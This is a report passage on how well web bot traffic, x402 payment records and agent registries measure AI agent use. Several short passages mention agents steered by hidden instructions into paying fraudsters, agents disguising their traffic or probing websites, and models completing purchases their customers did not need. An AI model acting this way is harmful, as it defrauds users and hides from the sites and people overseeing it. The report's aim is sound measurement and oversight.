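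Other agents browse in ways that look human. Cloudflare's Agent class includes Gemini or Claude controlling a Chrome browser. If that browser runs on the user's own computer, the visit comes from a familiar program at a home IP address, often with the user already logged in. The user may also take over partway through, making the visit partly human. Cloudflare acknowledges that bot traffic is blending with human traffic.

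Location data are a poor guide to where agents' users are. In June 2026, bots made 76.6% of requests from Singapore and 11.8% of those from Mexico, according to TechnologyChecker. HotHardware links Singapore's figure to the country's many data centres. An agent running on a server in Singapore for someone in Mexico would add to Singapore's share, so a national regulator couldn't use these figures to estimate how many of its citizens rely on agents.

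### False names

Counts of AI traffic based on crawlers' declared names can include programs that only pretend to be AI bots. HUMAN Security compared declared names with crawlers' behaviour and network addresses, and found that a significant portion of the requests claiming to come from ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity came from other sources. Attackers impersonate well-known AI crawlers because many sites let them through or exempt them from request limits. Manic (2026), in *Cloudflare*, describes a site where the largest apparent AI crawler was a program using a nonprofit's name while hunting for login credentials.

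Blocking gives operators a reason to disguise their agents. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked traffic in its Agent and Training classes on pages with advertisements, for sites that newly join its network. An agent that declares itself loses access to those pages, while one that passes for a person using Chrome may get through. In TechnologyChecker's June data, 78.6% of bot requests already identified themselves as coming from Chrome, compared with 68.3% of human requests. Blocking could therefore reduce the number of declared agents without reducing the total.

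Some agents also fake human activity on their user's behalf. HUMAN Security examined traffic from publicly exposed installations of OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, and found that some tagged their requests to look like visits from social media. Others searched for hidden folders on websites by guessing their names, a common preparation for an attack.

Even a correct label gives little information about intent. HUMAN Security describes a case in which someone used an AI browser agent to make 11 attempts to add cards to an account and six to complete a payment, apparently to find out which cards worked. A shopper's agent with an expired card might begin the same way, and both would count as agent traffic.

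### Changes in the labels

The share can also move because the operator changes how it classifies traffic. TechnologyChecker found that the worldwide bot share averaged 35.2% from 1 to 23 September 2026 and 39.6% over the last week of the month. The rise began on the same day in the United States, Germany and Singapore. TechnologyChecker suspects a change in what Cloudflare classifies as automated, which seems more likely than bot traffic increasing in three distant countries on the same day.

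Anthropic's share of verified-bot requests made a similar jump in June, from less than 2.6% to 12.7% in one month. Claude-User, which fetches pages for users of Claude, appeared among the busiest bots at the same time. TechnologyChecker attributes this to Cloudflare having begun to verify Claude-User as Anthropic's.

Cloudflare also revises old data. It later reclassified some AI crawling from search to training, which raised training's share for August 2026 from 40% to 48%. Anyone using these figures to detect a sudden change in agent use would first have to rule out a change in labels. Cloudflare published no note explaining the September rise.

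### What the sellers gain

Cloudflare and HUMAN Security sell products that become more valuable as automated traffic grows. Cloudflare's September announcement of its traffic figures also advertised tools for identifying agents, deciding which to admit and charging them for access. Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026) notes that Prince was pushing publishers towards deals in which crawlers pay for pages. Cloudflare's finance chief predicted on an earnings call that machine traffic could reach 1,000 times human traffic within five years, according to TechSpot's *Cloudflare says humans could become a "rounding error"* (2026).

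The companies' commercial interest shows mainly in which figures they promote and how they label them, which isn't evidence that they invented the figures. "Bots pass humans" attracts more attention than the finding that declared AI bots made 4.2% of page requests, and "7,851%" attracts more than "1.7%". Cloudflare also publishes the less dramatic series, which outsiders have used to correct the headlines.

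### How far the share can be trusted

The measure's main strength is its availability. Anyone can use Radar for free, and its daily data let outsiders notice a change within days. Few other indicators of agent use offer this. But Cloudflare alone decides how to label the traffic, and outsiders cannot reproduce its classification from the raw requests. HUMAN Security publishes its agent figures once a year, as percentages without volumes, and they cover only a subset of its customers.

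An outsider would find it hard to inflate the global bot share. Cloudflare handled an average of more than 81 million requests a second in 2025. Raising the bot share of all requests from 35.5% to 36.5% would take about 1.3 million extra requests every second, and Cloudflare would probably block many of them. The agent share is easier to inflate because so few requests are classed as coming from agents. An agent's owner can also easily hide it by changing its declared name or running it in an ordinary browser.

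Validity is this indicator's weakest point. Bots' share of traffic is almost useless as a measure of agents, and agents' share would still depend on how many pages each task takes and whether fetchers are counted as agents. Counts for individual agent products are somewhat better for tracking correlated failure, since Comet and ChatGPT Agent made up nearly all the agent traffic that HUMAN Security identified in 2025.

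The kinds of pages agents visit are better evidence of their access than the amount of traffic they generate. In HUMAN Security's data, 77% of agent activity was on product and search pages, 8.8% on account pages, 5% on login steps and 2.3% at checkouts. An agent on an account page is often working inside a user's logged-in session, where it may be able to change an address or cancel an order. If the mix of websites stayed the same, a rise in the account-page share would be more concerning than a rise in total agent traffic. HUMAN Security would need to publish that share more than once a year for anyone to notice a rise in time.

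## Payments started by agents

HUMAN Security found that 2.3% of agent activity was on checkout pages, but a visit to a checkout page doesn't show whether any money moved. Payment records show that, but they are less informative about who decided to spend the money.

An agent can take part in a purchase in three ways. In an example from Activant Capital's *Agentic Commerce* (2026), someone asks a chatbot for headphones under $300, reads its three or four suggestions and buys a pair on the shop's website. That agent only suggests what to buy and needs no access to money. A second agent might fill the basket, enter the address and ask before paying. A third might have a card or digital wallet and permission to use it, and pay without asking first.

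Some arrangements fall between the second and third. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* describes one in which a user sets a budget and a list of permitted sellers, and the agent then makes thousands of small payments. The user has approved the spending in general but hasn't seen any of the purchases.

### How an x402 payment works

Most public data on agent payments comes from x402, a protocol that lets software pay for a web resource with a stablecoin, a digital token meant to keep the value of a dollar. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase developed it with Cloudflare and launched it in May 2025. It is named after the web status code "402 Payment Required", which Visa says engineers reserved in 1997 for a kind of online payment that never came into use.

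Suppose an agent needs a company's address, and a data service sells lookups for one cent.

1. The agent asks the service for the address.
2. The service replies with code 402, its price and the wallet to pay.
3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation to transfer one cent, and the agent repeats its request with the authorisation attached.
4. A facilitator, which handles payments for sellers, checks the authorisation and submits it to a blockchain. The facilitator pays the network's fee, known as gas.
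5. The service sends the address.

The blockchain records the payer's wallet, the recipient's wallet, the amount, the time and the facilitator. It doesn't record the web request, so nobody can tell from it what the agent bought or whether the seller delivered. A short script that looks up one address every hour would go through the same five steps as an agent and leave the same record. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, adds that load tests and people paying themselves look the same. The record also doesn't show whether the agent asked its owner before signing, so the second and third kinds of agent are indistinguishable.

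Anyone measuring exposure to prompt injection needs to know whether an agent or a script is making the payments, because prompt injection can make an agent pay a fraudster but can't redirect a script that always pays the same address. For some other purposes, the difference may not matter. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) would include a simple script with authority over a wallet alongside agents, because it can move assets. A fault in either could empty the wallet.

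### Counting payments on Base

*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough count so far. It covers Base, the blockchain that carries most x402 activity, for the 280 days from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026.

The blockchain doesn't label payments as x402, so they counted a payment if it used the right kind of signed authorisation and one of 30 known facilitators had submitted it. Either condition alone would have been far too loose. All authorisations of that kind came to $772 million, and everything sent by the addresses that had ever submitted one came to $42.3 billion. The two conditions together gave 136,708,672 payments worth $44.1 million, an average of 32 cents. (A looser method found another 49.5 million payments worth $9.0 million on Solana, a second blockchain, which Ling and colleagues kept separate.)

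The payments came from 491,587 wallets, but that number makes the market look broader than it is. The 112 busiest wallets made half of the payments, and when Ling and colleagues grouped wallets by operator, they found that just three operators accounted for half.

There were also far fewer sellers than offers. The main catalogue of x402 services listed 25,163 offers on Base, but these used 811 payment addresses. Of those addresses, 624 had received a payment and 249 had earned at least $10.

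### Does the money leave?

Wash trading is trading with oneself to make a market look busy. Investigators usually look for machine-like timing, identical amounts and wallets that share a source of funds. Agents making real purchases can show all three signs, because they are automated, often pay a fixed price per request, and may use wallets that one company funds for all its customers.

Ling and colleagues therefore relied mainly on a different test, whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's control. They traced where each wallet's money came from and grouped wallets into a cluster if the same source had funded them and almost no others, or if their addresses shared an improbable pattern of characters. They then sorted the payments into three classes.

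| Class | What the record shows | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet paid itself, or no money ever left the cluster | 21.20% | $23.9 million |
| Internal | Payer and recipient are in one cluster, but some money leaves it | 63.78% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed | The money reached someone outside any cluster linked to the payer | 15.02% | $12.8 million |

Three wallets made nearly all of the self-payments. They paid themselves 27.1 million times in November 2025 and then all stopped within two seconds of each other. The largest internal cluster belongs to an operator called lnpay. Its 337 wallets each started with $40 or $50 from the same funder. They made 31.6 million payments to a single address, which received $415,765 and returned 98.34% of it to the funder.

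Some internal payments may reflect real purchases, since a company that holds wallets for its customers might move tokens between its own addresses to keep track of what they buy. According to Jun's *x402 on Polygon* (2026), lnpay's product page carries the name of AIsa, a platform that charges agents per request for data such as posts from X. Ling and colleagues reply that nobody counts a card processor's internal bookkeeping as sales. That is a good reason to leave internal payments out of a count of customers, but a weaker reason to leave them out of a count of agents' actions, because an agent that collects data has acted regardless of which wallet receives the payment.

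Some of the links between wallets could also be wrong. If the wallets in every internal cluster based on shared funding alone were actually independent, the fictitious and internal classes together would still make up 72.38% of payments, down from 84.98%.

### Between $187,861 and $20.3 million

Subtracting the fictitious payments leaves $20,258,746, which Ling and colleagues treat as the upper bound on genuine demand. Their lower bound, $187,861, counts only unattributed payments to services in the catalogue. The upper bound is about 108 times the lower one.

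The lower bound is less certain than it appears because, as Ling and colleagues acknowledge, failing to find a link between a payer and a seller doesn't prove that they are unrelated. Neither bound applies specifically to spending by agents, since a developer who tries out a service with a script also counts as an independent customer.

To learn more about the unattributed payments, Ling and colleagues had seven people judge 500 payers from their behaviour, then trained statistical models on the 438 clear verdicts. The models flagged 87.82% of the 457,400 unattributed payers as behaving like manufactured traffic. Ling and colleagues warn that the judges may have relied on a stereotype of fake traffic, which real agents could easily fit.

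The evidence on timing has a similar problem. Wallets that paid services in the catalogue had a strong daily rhythm, while wallets in the fictitious and internal clusters paid at nearly the same rate day and night. A daily rhythm suggests that a person prompts the purchases. An agent working alone overnight would look more like the wallets in those clusters, so a filter based on timing might remove the most autonomous agents first.

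### The price of a fake payment

Ling and colleagues estimate that anyone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments for about $355,583 in gas, with a plausible range of $96,000 to $554,000. The facilitator pays for the gas, which comes to roughly a quarter of a cent per payment. The operator loses only the money that doesn't return to it, which for lnpay was $6,917, or about one cent for every 46 payments.

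Operators have reasons to inflate payment counts. Public websites rank x402 services by number of payments, and the promoters of some crypto tokens cite these counts as a selling point. The pattern of growth also fits inflated counts better than adoption. Between October and November 2025, the number of paying wallets fell by about a third, from 175,234 to 118,764, while payments per wallet rose from 23 to 541.

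On 1 January 2026 Coinbase, the largest facilitator, began charging a fee per payment, and the daily count fell by about 684,000, the largest lasting fall in the series. Some operators were winding down their wallets in the same weeks, so the fee may not explain all of the fall.

### How much of it is agents

Hodge tries to determine how much of the money came from agents, a question Ling and colleagues leave open. He starts with $52.7 million in 198.9 million payments on Base, Solana and Polygon since May 2025. He removes wallets that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. This leaves $25.62 million, to which he applies two tests for agents.

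Under the permissive test, a payer could plausibly be an agent if a facilitator submitted its payments, the payments average less than a dollar, and the amounts vary. Under the strict test, the payer must also have kept this up for months, and must either have paid more than one seller or appear in a public agent registry under the ERC-8004 standard. Hodge reports that payments meeting the permissive test make up 7.5% of the screened total, and those meeting the strict test make up 0.6%. The dollar amounts are as follows.

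| Step | Amount | Share of all settled value |
|---|---|---|
| Settled through known facilitators | $52.7 million | 100% |
| Left after the three screens | $25.62 million | 48.6% |
| Passes the permissive test | about $1.92 million | 3.6% |
| Passes the strict test | about $154,000 | 0.3% |

The strict figure averages just under $10,000 a month over the roughly 16 months of data. Hodge says agents moved $5,000 to $11,000 a month during 2026, so he seems to have used something close to the strict test for that range.

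Hodge presents the two results as bounds, but the true figure could lie outside them. An agent that buys a one-cent weather forecast every morning fails even the permissive test, because its payments never vary. Hodge concedes that many of today's agents may work like this, and Ling and colleagues regard fixed prices as normal for agents. An agent that books hotel rooms fails because it spends too much. Excluding such agents could greatly affect the dollar total, since payments above one dollar make up about 95% of x402's value, according to TFTC, a bitcoin news site citing data from the analytics firm Chainalysis. Conversely, a script that buys documents priced by length passes the permissive test, and it also passes the strict one if it runs for months and uses two sellers.

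The strict result of $154,000 is close to Ling and colleagues' lower bound of $187,861, but this is probably a coincidence. One is an estimate of spending by agents and the other of spending by independent customers at listed services, and nobody has measured how much they overlap.

### Why the published totals disagree

In March 2026 Bloomberg reported that agents had made $24 million of payments in 30 days, a figure from x402's own website. *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, by Levine, an investor at the crypto arm of Andreessen Horowitz, compared this with other data for the same 30 days. Levine found about $3 million of payments in blockchain records compiled by the data company Allium. A filter built by the analytics firm Artemis to remove payments from wallets that paid themselves or cycled funds between addresses reduced the total to $1.6 million.

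Most of that reduction, from $24 million to $3 million, reflects a disagreement over how much money moved at all, not wash trading. The most likely explanation is that the website was out of date. In July, the crypto exchange LCX found the same $24 million on x402's homepage, still labelled as the total for the past 30 days and now accompanied by a count of 75 million payments. Ling and colleagues measured about 145,500 payments a day on Base in the first half of 2026, or 4.4 million in 30 days. The homepage count is much closer to the November 2025 peak, when Base alone handled 64 million payments.

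According to figures Visa published with Artemis in July, x402 had processed $15.0 million in 109.6 million payments by 21 April 2026, excluding the wash trading and tests that Artemis had identified. Visa's article says that the average payment is a fraction of a cent, but these totals work out to 13.7 cents per payment. The Machine Payments Protocol (MPP), a newer system from the payments company Stripe and the blockchain Tempo, had settled $25,000 in 115,000 payments, or about 22 cents each. In June, Crypto News Navigator reported averages from Artemis of about 11 cents for x402 and 9 cents for MPP, which also contradict the article.

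Visa may have meant the typical payment rather than the average, and the two can differ widely. Bitquery, another blockchain-data company, counted 18.3 million x402 payments on five blockchains in August 2026, worth $2.6 billion, an average of about $142. Nearly 90% of the value passed through one bridge, a service that moves tokens between blockchains. The payments that Bitquery attributes to agents on Base and Polygon made up about 70% of the count but only about $57,000 of the value, or less than half a cent each.

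The main studies cover different periods and remove different things.

| Source | Period | Total before filtering | Total after filtering | What the filter removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | September 2025 to June 2026, Base only | $44.1 million | $187,861 to $20.3 million | Fictitious payments; for the lower figure, also everything except unattributed payments to listed services |
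| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026 | $52.7 million | $25.62 million | Self-payments, bulk flows, sellers with few buyers |
| Visa | May 2025 to April 2026 | Not comparable | $15.0 million | Wash trading and tests identified by Artemis |
| Levine | 30 days in early 2026 | $3 million | $1.6 million | Wash trading identified by Artemis |

The unfiltered totals are quite close. Ling and colleagues count $53.2 million on Base and Solana together, while Hodge counts $52.7 million over a longer period and with one more blockchain included. They differ mostly on which payments to filter out.

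Artemis's filter seems fairly lenient. It kept 109.6 million payments, whereas Ling and colleagues found only 20.5 million on Base that left the payer's cluster. Jun reports that Artemis classified about 2.2 million payments on Polygon as real in the second half of January 2026. Jun's own unfiltered count for that period was 2.1 million, so the filter must have let nearly all of them through. Thirty new wallets made 91.8% of these payments, almost all of which were for exactly one cent and went to the same address, again AIsa's. The activity nearly stopped at the start of February. Jun couldn't tell from the blockchain whether this was a large test of real agents or an attempt to inflate the figures.

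### Purchases on cards

Agents acting for consumers probably spend more by card than in stablecoins. Visa expects cards to handle consumer-sized purchases such as flights, and stablecoins to handle payments of less than a dollar between programs. Just 1,000 card purchases of $200 each would exceed Hodge's strict estimate for the whole history of x402, and a million purchases of $50 each would roughly match the total that x402's known facilitators have settled.

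The card networks have disclosed very little about the volume of payments started by agents. Visa (2025) said in December that its partners had completed "hundreds" of controlled purchases started by agents, and predicted that millions of consumers would buy through agents by the 2026 holiday season. Its announcements since then have mostly been about products, such as the partnership with OpenAI and the directory of verified agents that Visa (2026) presented in June. The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* reports that Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, told investors on the company's third-quarter call in 2026 that agent purchases were not yet significant overall but were growing every week. The dollar value of these purchases can't be calculated from weekly growth without a starting level.

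Stripe and OpenAI created a standard that lets people complete a purchase inside a conversation with an AI assistant, and these purchases are also hard to see from outside. Hodge compares this standard with x402, MPP and a standard from Google, and finds that only x402's full volume is directly visible on a blockchain. MPP also accepts cards, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Teams With Stripe on Agent Payments*. The open dataset from Dune, a blockchain-data provider, covers only the part of MPP that settles on Tempo's blockchain.

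Even a published total of payments started by agents would need a breakdown by type of approval, because a purchase that someone confirms in a chat window involves much less autonomy than one an agent makes overnight from a budget.

Card networks are better placed than blockchain researchers to produce such a breakdown. Mastercard's Agent Pay checks that the buyer has authorised the agent and notifies both the shop and the buyer's bank that an agent is involved. A related product records what the buyer intended to buy. These records would still miss purchases in which an agent types a saved card number into an ordinary checkout form.

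### Judging payments as an indicator

The number of x402 payments is nearly useless as a measure of agent use. Ling and colleagues traced most of the payments to operators moving money within their own clusters, and a single operator can multiply the count within weeks. The unfiltered value of the payments is not much better, since more than half of it on Base was fictitious. Filtered value is more informative, but it depends on assumptions about how agents behave that nobody has checked against known agents.

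x402 data are very easy to obtain. Anyone can read the blockchain within minutes of a payment, and Levine spent 47 cents on the data for his comparison. But ready-made datasets can carry misleading labels. Dune's table is called "agentic payments" and includes every payment that a known facilitator settles, whether or not an agent made it. The more careful analyses also arrive late. The Block's *Visa says stablecoins will power micro-commerce in AI agentic economy* (2026) dates the Visa and Artemis report to mid-July, nearly three months after its data end. For cards, outsiders have almost nothing.

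Payment counts are also much easier to inflate than token counts. Doubling the count on Base for the whole 280 days would cost about $355,583, most of it paid by the facilitators, while doubling OpenRouter's tokens for one month would cost about $110 million. The total value of payments is also cheap to inflate, because whoever fakes the payments gets the money back.

Filters make forgery harder, though perhaps not by much. A forger can meet Hodge's minimum of ten buyers by creating ten wallets. Ling and colleagues don't link wallets just because their money came from the same exchange, since that would group thousands of strangers together. A forger who funds each wallet through an exchange might therefore avoid detection. Artemis keeps its rules secret to make evasion harder, but this means outsiders can't check why it accepted the 30 wallets on Polygon.

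An operator can also easily hide agent spending. Some sellers let an agent buy in batches, MPP can meter many purchases off the blockchain and settle them together, and the agent can pay by card.

### Which financial risks would show up

Payment data can reveal shared points of failure. Coinbase handled 63.5% of x402 payments on Base, and another facilitator, Dexter, handled 67.7% on Solana. Hodge found that 99.6% of x402's value settled in one stablecoin, USDC. If USDC lost its value or Coinbase's facilitator stopped working, many agents would become unable to pay at the same time. Little money is at stake for now, and the same data would show if that changed.

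The data can also show that some agents have access to money, and a sustained rise in filtered value would suggest that people are trusting them with more of it. Monitoring systems built for human customers could miss such a rise because, as Hodge points out, agents' payments are too small to trigger value-based alerts and too numerous for count-based alerts to work as intended.

Payment records don't distinguish mistaken purchases from successful sales. Visa tested 22 AI models on 15 shopping tasks in which the model had to find out what a customer needed and then decide whether to buy. The models failed 42.8% of the runs, and 54% of the failed runs still ended in a purchase. About 23% of all runs therefore ended in a purchase that didn't fit the customer's needs or that the model hadn't asked enough questions to justify. The test doesn't yet cover the checkout.

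Fraud is mostly invisible in x402 data for the same reason. If a hidden instruction makes an agent pay the wrong seller, the agent's wallet signs the authorisation as usual. The data also wouldn't include a company's agent paying a forged invoice by bank transfer, or financial agents all withdrawing their owners' bank deposits at once.

The share of agent purchases that customers dispute or return would be a more useful warning of mistakes and fraud than the amount agents spend. Card networks could calculate this share for purchases labelled as made by agents. There would be little data to calculate it for x402, because there is no settled procedure for disputing payments between agents.

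## Registered and authenticated agent identities

Payment and traffic records often show that a program did something without showing whose program it was. An agent identity links an action to a particular agent, or at least to whoever runs it. Researchers could also count identities to estimate how many agents exist, but the result would depend on what they count as an identity.

Suppose a company builds 100 agents to book appointments. It enters all 100 in a public register and issues login credentials to 60. When someone sends each agent a message, 30 reply, and 12 of those have booked something this month. A report could give any of these four numbers as the company's "number of agents", though only the last measures what the agents are doing. Counts of register entries and credentials are stocks, so they would still include these agents if the company abandoned the project.

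### An open register

Ethereum's *ERC-8004* is a standard for registers on public blockchains, where anyone with a digital wallet can register an agent. The owner sends a transaction to the register, which creates a token with the next free number and assigns it to the owner's wallet. The token can hold the address of a registration file that describes the agent and lists the services others can use to reach it. The owner can also leave the address blank and fill it in later, or transfer the token to someone else.

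Registering an agent doesn't require ever running it, so an owner can register one that doesn't exist. An entry proves only that whoever controlled a particular wallet created it, and the wallet's owner can stay anonymous. Ethereum acknowledges that the standard can't guarantee advertised capabilities work or are harmless.

### What 173,473 entries contain

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every ERC-8004 registration on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains from the launch in late January 2026 to 13 May. The researchers tried to retrieve each entry's registration file and checked whether it followed the standard. The table converts their percentages into approximate numbers of agents.

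| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 | 173,473 |
| Entry gives an address for a file | 15,000 | 82,000 | 32,000 | 129,000 |
| File is valid | 9,500 | 75,100 | 13,700 | 98,300 |
| Valid file lists a service | 1,000 (3%) | 3,600 (4%) | 7,600 (15%) | 12,200 (7%) |

That leaves about 12,200 agents that someone could plausibly use. The published shares are rounded, so the true number could be between about 11,400 and 13,100.

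Some of the 12,200 probably don't work. The paper's abstract calls their services "live", but the analysis counts any service listed in a valid file, whether or not it responds. The count may also miss some working agents, because a file fails the validity test if one field doesn't exactly match the standard's wording. Including services listed in files that fail raises the total to about 13,900.

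Counting how many agents did anything is harder still, because they work outside the blockchain. Xiong and colleagues instead checked whether owners maintained their entries after setting them up, for example by updating the file or replying to reviews. Only 0.9% of agents, or roughly 1,600, had both a fairly complete file and an owner who did this. Because this measures the owner's maintenance of the entry, an agent that works every day but never needs a new description would count as inactive.

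On Ethereum, 446 transactions that each registered several agents produced 48.3% of all entries. The largest registered 182 agents. The top 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of the agents on Ethereum and 54.9% on Base.

BNB Smart Chain looks much less concentrated. Only 22 of its agents were registered in batches, and the top 1% of wallets own 12.1% of its agents. But among its agents with a usable description, 85.2% use one of two templates, both about trading. These agents could come from a popular product that gives each customer an agent, or from a few operators with thousands of wallets.

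One account can also hold many identities for legitimate reasons. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to separate addresses. Another platform, Olas, keeps 605 identities, each linked to a different service, in one shared contract. The number of wallets therefore doesn't reliably indicate the number of operators.

Early registration data may reflect the launch more than later use. Ethereum's register added more than 13,000 agents on its first day, and registrations then slowed sharply. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000 agents, so it probably describes only first-day registrations.

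*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports over 550,000 agent identities in blockchain-based markets by October 2026. That is more than three times the May total, but it may cover more blockchains or other registers, so it doesn't show that ERC-8004 registrations tripled in five months. If 7% of these identities had a valid file and a listed service, about 38,500 would be plausibly usable, but nobody has shown that the share stayed the same.

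### Reviews don't separate real agents from placeholders

ERC-8004 also has a register of customer reviews, but counting only reviewed agents is a worse filter than checking the files. By mid-May, 34,461 agents had at least one review, nearly three times the number with a valid file and a listed service. On Base alone, more than 20,000 reviewed agents had no valid file listing a service.

The register stops owners from reviewing their own agents, but an owner can get around this by sending a little money to a new wallet and posting the review from there. To find such cases, Xiong and colleagues traced which wallet first sent money to each reviewer and flagged reviewers who shared a funder. They flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Without the flagged reviews, 15.8% of reviewed agents on Ethereum, 77.9% on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base would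 have no reviews.

Wallets that share a funder aren't necessarily coordinated, since the funder could be a crypto exchange that strangers use. But some of the behaviour is hard to explain without coordination. One operator on Base funded 80 wallets that each gave perfect scores to ten agents, and 79 of those wallets never made another transaction. On each of the three blockchains, at least 98.7% of reviews had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task.

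Posting a fake review also cost very little, with a median fee of $0.055 on Ethereum and $0.0027 on Base. One perfect score was enough to raise the median agent's average to 90 out of 100.

### Company directories

Companies can also keep private registers of the agents they use. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, for example, adds agents to the kind of directory companies already use for staff accounts. Someone at the company creates an account for the agent and decides what it may do. When the agent needs to open a mailbox or a database, it presents its credentials, and the directory checks them and can log the sign-in.

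*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work within one organisation's systems, from global identifiers, which work anywhere on the internet. A directory account is usually local. If a company's agent wrote to a dentist, the dentist couldn't look up the agent's account unless the company linked it to a global identifier and vouched for it.

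An account in a well-run directory proves more about the operator than an ERC-8004 entry does. It shows that someone authorized to create accounts set it up, and shows which permissions the agent has. It doesn't show whether a person approves the agent's actions, or whether the account belongs to an AI agent, since an ordinary script can use one too.

Directories could fill a large gap in the other indicators because they can include agents that work entirely inside a company and never visit a public website or make a payment. With sign-in logs, a company could exclude dormant accounts and count only the agents active in a given month. It would still miss agents that employees run under their own logins, because the logs would attribute the agents' activity to the employees.

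### Signed web requests

Web Bot Auth lets automated programs sign their web requests so that websites can check where the requests came from. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the current version, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google.

Suppose the provider of the dentist agent adopts it.

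1. The provider creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a web address it controls.
2. When the agent requests the dentist's booking page, it signs the request with the private key and includes the address of the public key. The signature covers the name of the dentist's site and has an expiry time, ideally no more than 24 hours away.
3. The dentist's site fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature.

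This solves much of the problem of false names in web traffic, because only someone with OpenAI's private key could sign as OpenAI.

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key from that address signed the message. Meunier and Major stress that a signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether it is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. Simple scripts can also sign their requests, so a signature isn't evidence of autonomy.

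The basic version of the signature covers the site's name but not the page or the content of the message. Someone who intercepted the agent's request could attach its signature to a different request to the same site until the signature expired. Providers can prevent some of this by signing more of the request, but the draft doesn't require them to.

Anyone can start signing, and an operator with a bad record can abandon its address and publish new keys at another. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because the protocol is meant for honest operators that want websites to recognise them.

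Some companies add their own checks. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* defines a "signed agent" as one that is generally directed by an end user, has its requests signed by its hosting platform, and complies with Cloudflare's policy. Entries in Cloudflare's public bot directory can give the address of the keys used to verify a bot's signatures and show whether its operator controls it directly or end users can control it.

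Adoption has begun, but its extent is unclear because many agents that don't sign their requests look like people using Chrome. According to *web-bot-auth*, an undated explainer on a personal blog, OpenAI signs requests from its browsing agent Operator, Google is experimenting with signatures, and Cloudflare, Amazon Web Services and the hosting company Vercel can check them.

### The case for agent IDs

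*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes a more ambitious proposal, which is to give an ID to each instance of an AI system, roughly one user's chat session or one running agent. The ID would combine a unique identifier with information about the instance, such as a description of the underlying system, a record of past incidents and links to any other agents the instance has created. The paper compares this to an aircraft's tail number, which investigators can use to look up that plane's maintenance history.

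One of their examples is an agent that malfunctions and starts spamming discussion forums. A forum can block the agent's access, but the agent can then move on to another site. If every site received the same ID for the agent, they could all report the agent to the company running it, which could shut it down. This would help most when the user runs many agents in the background and isn't watching any of them.

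In another example, someone tells an agent to run a phone scam, and it creates sub-agents through several AI companies to make the calls. If the phone company recorded each sub-agent's ID, and each ID linked to the original agent, the police could trace the calls to one user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably do this anyway by tracing internet addresses, so the IDs might only save time.

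IDs could also produce better statistics than any existing register. In the earlier *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues suggested using them to measure how far agents operate in high-risk settings. For example, if hospitals recorded the ID of every agent that opened a patient's file, someone could count those agents each month. *IDs for AI Systems* sketches a format with one part for the system and another for the instance, so the same records would show how many of those agents ran on one system, which would help with spotting correlated failures.

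Agent IDs also create privacy and security risks. A long-lived ID can work like a tracking cookie and reveal a lot about its user. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could use IDs to target particular agents, or steal the IDs. An innocent user might then be accused of something a thief's agent did. Partly for these reasons, Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments and would keep services open to agents without IDs. They think the case for IDs is strongest where agents move large sums or contact people.

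### Agents that won't register

An agent of most concern may not carry an ID of its own. A scammer can use an AI company that doesn't issue IDs, run an open-weight model at home, or borrow someone else's ID. Chan and colleagues acknowledge all three possibilities.

Selective registration could also make the register's statistics misleading. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 agents are malicious, and 90% of the honest agents register but only 5% of the malicious ones do. The register would contain 89,150 agents, 50 of them malicious. Estimating the malicious share of all agents from the register would give about 0.06%, when the true share is 1%.

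The best reply is to require an ID at the point where an agent could do harm. A phone company could refuse to connect agents without one, and a bank could ask for one before a large transfer. But these services have to recognise an agent before they can ask for its ID. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that this is easier for services that deal only with agents than for those that also serve other users. A phone company can't easily tell whether a human-sounding caller is an agent, and online tests meant to keep bots out are becoming less reliable.

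The objection matters much less for accidents. A company whose agent might delete a live database usually has no reason to hide the agent, and would benefit if others could find its owner quickly. The objection also matters less for correlated failure, since most agents that share a fault will belong to honest users. A register would be least informative about misuse, even if it included nearly every honest user's agent.

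### One agent, many identities

Even without fraud, identities and agents don't match one to one. The dentist agent could have an account in its operator's directory, entries on three blockchains and a new instance ID for every session. Adding up the entries in these registers would count it at least five times.

Duplicates are hard to remove because links between an agent's identities are mostly voluntary. Xiong and colleagues found 629 agents whose files listed registrations on two or more blockchains, including 197 that listed exactly the three blockchains they studied. That is only 0.4% of all registrations, but nobody verifies these listings, and an agent that doesn't list its other registrations looks like several unrelated agents.

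The way an agent is defined can also inflate the number of IDs. Under the proposal by Chan and colleagues, regenerating a chatbot's answer creates a new instance, which would get its own ID. Doing this ten times in one conversation would add ten IDs without using AI for anything new. But if someone combined two instances into a larger system on their own computer, the companies running those instances might not notice, so the combined agent might have no ID of its own.

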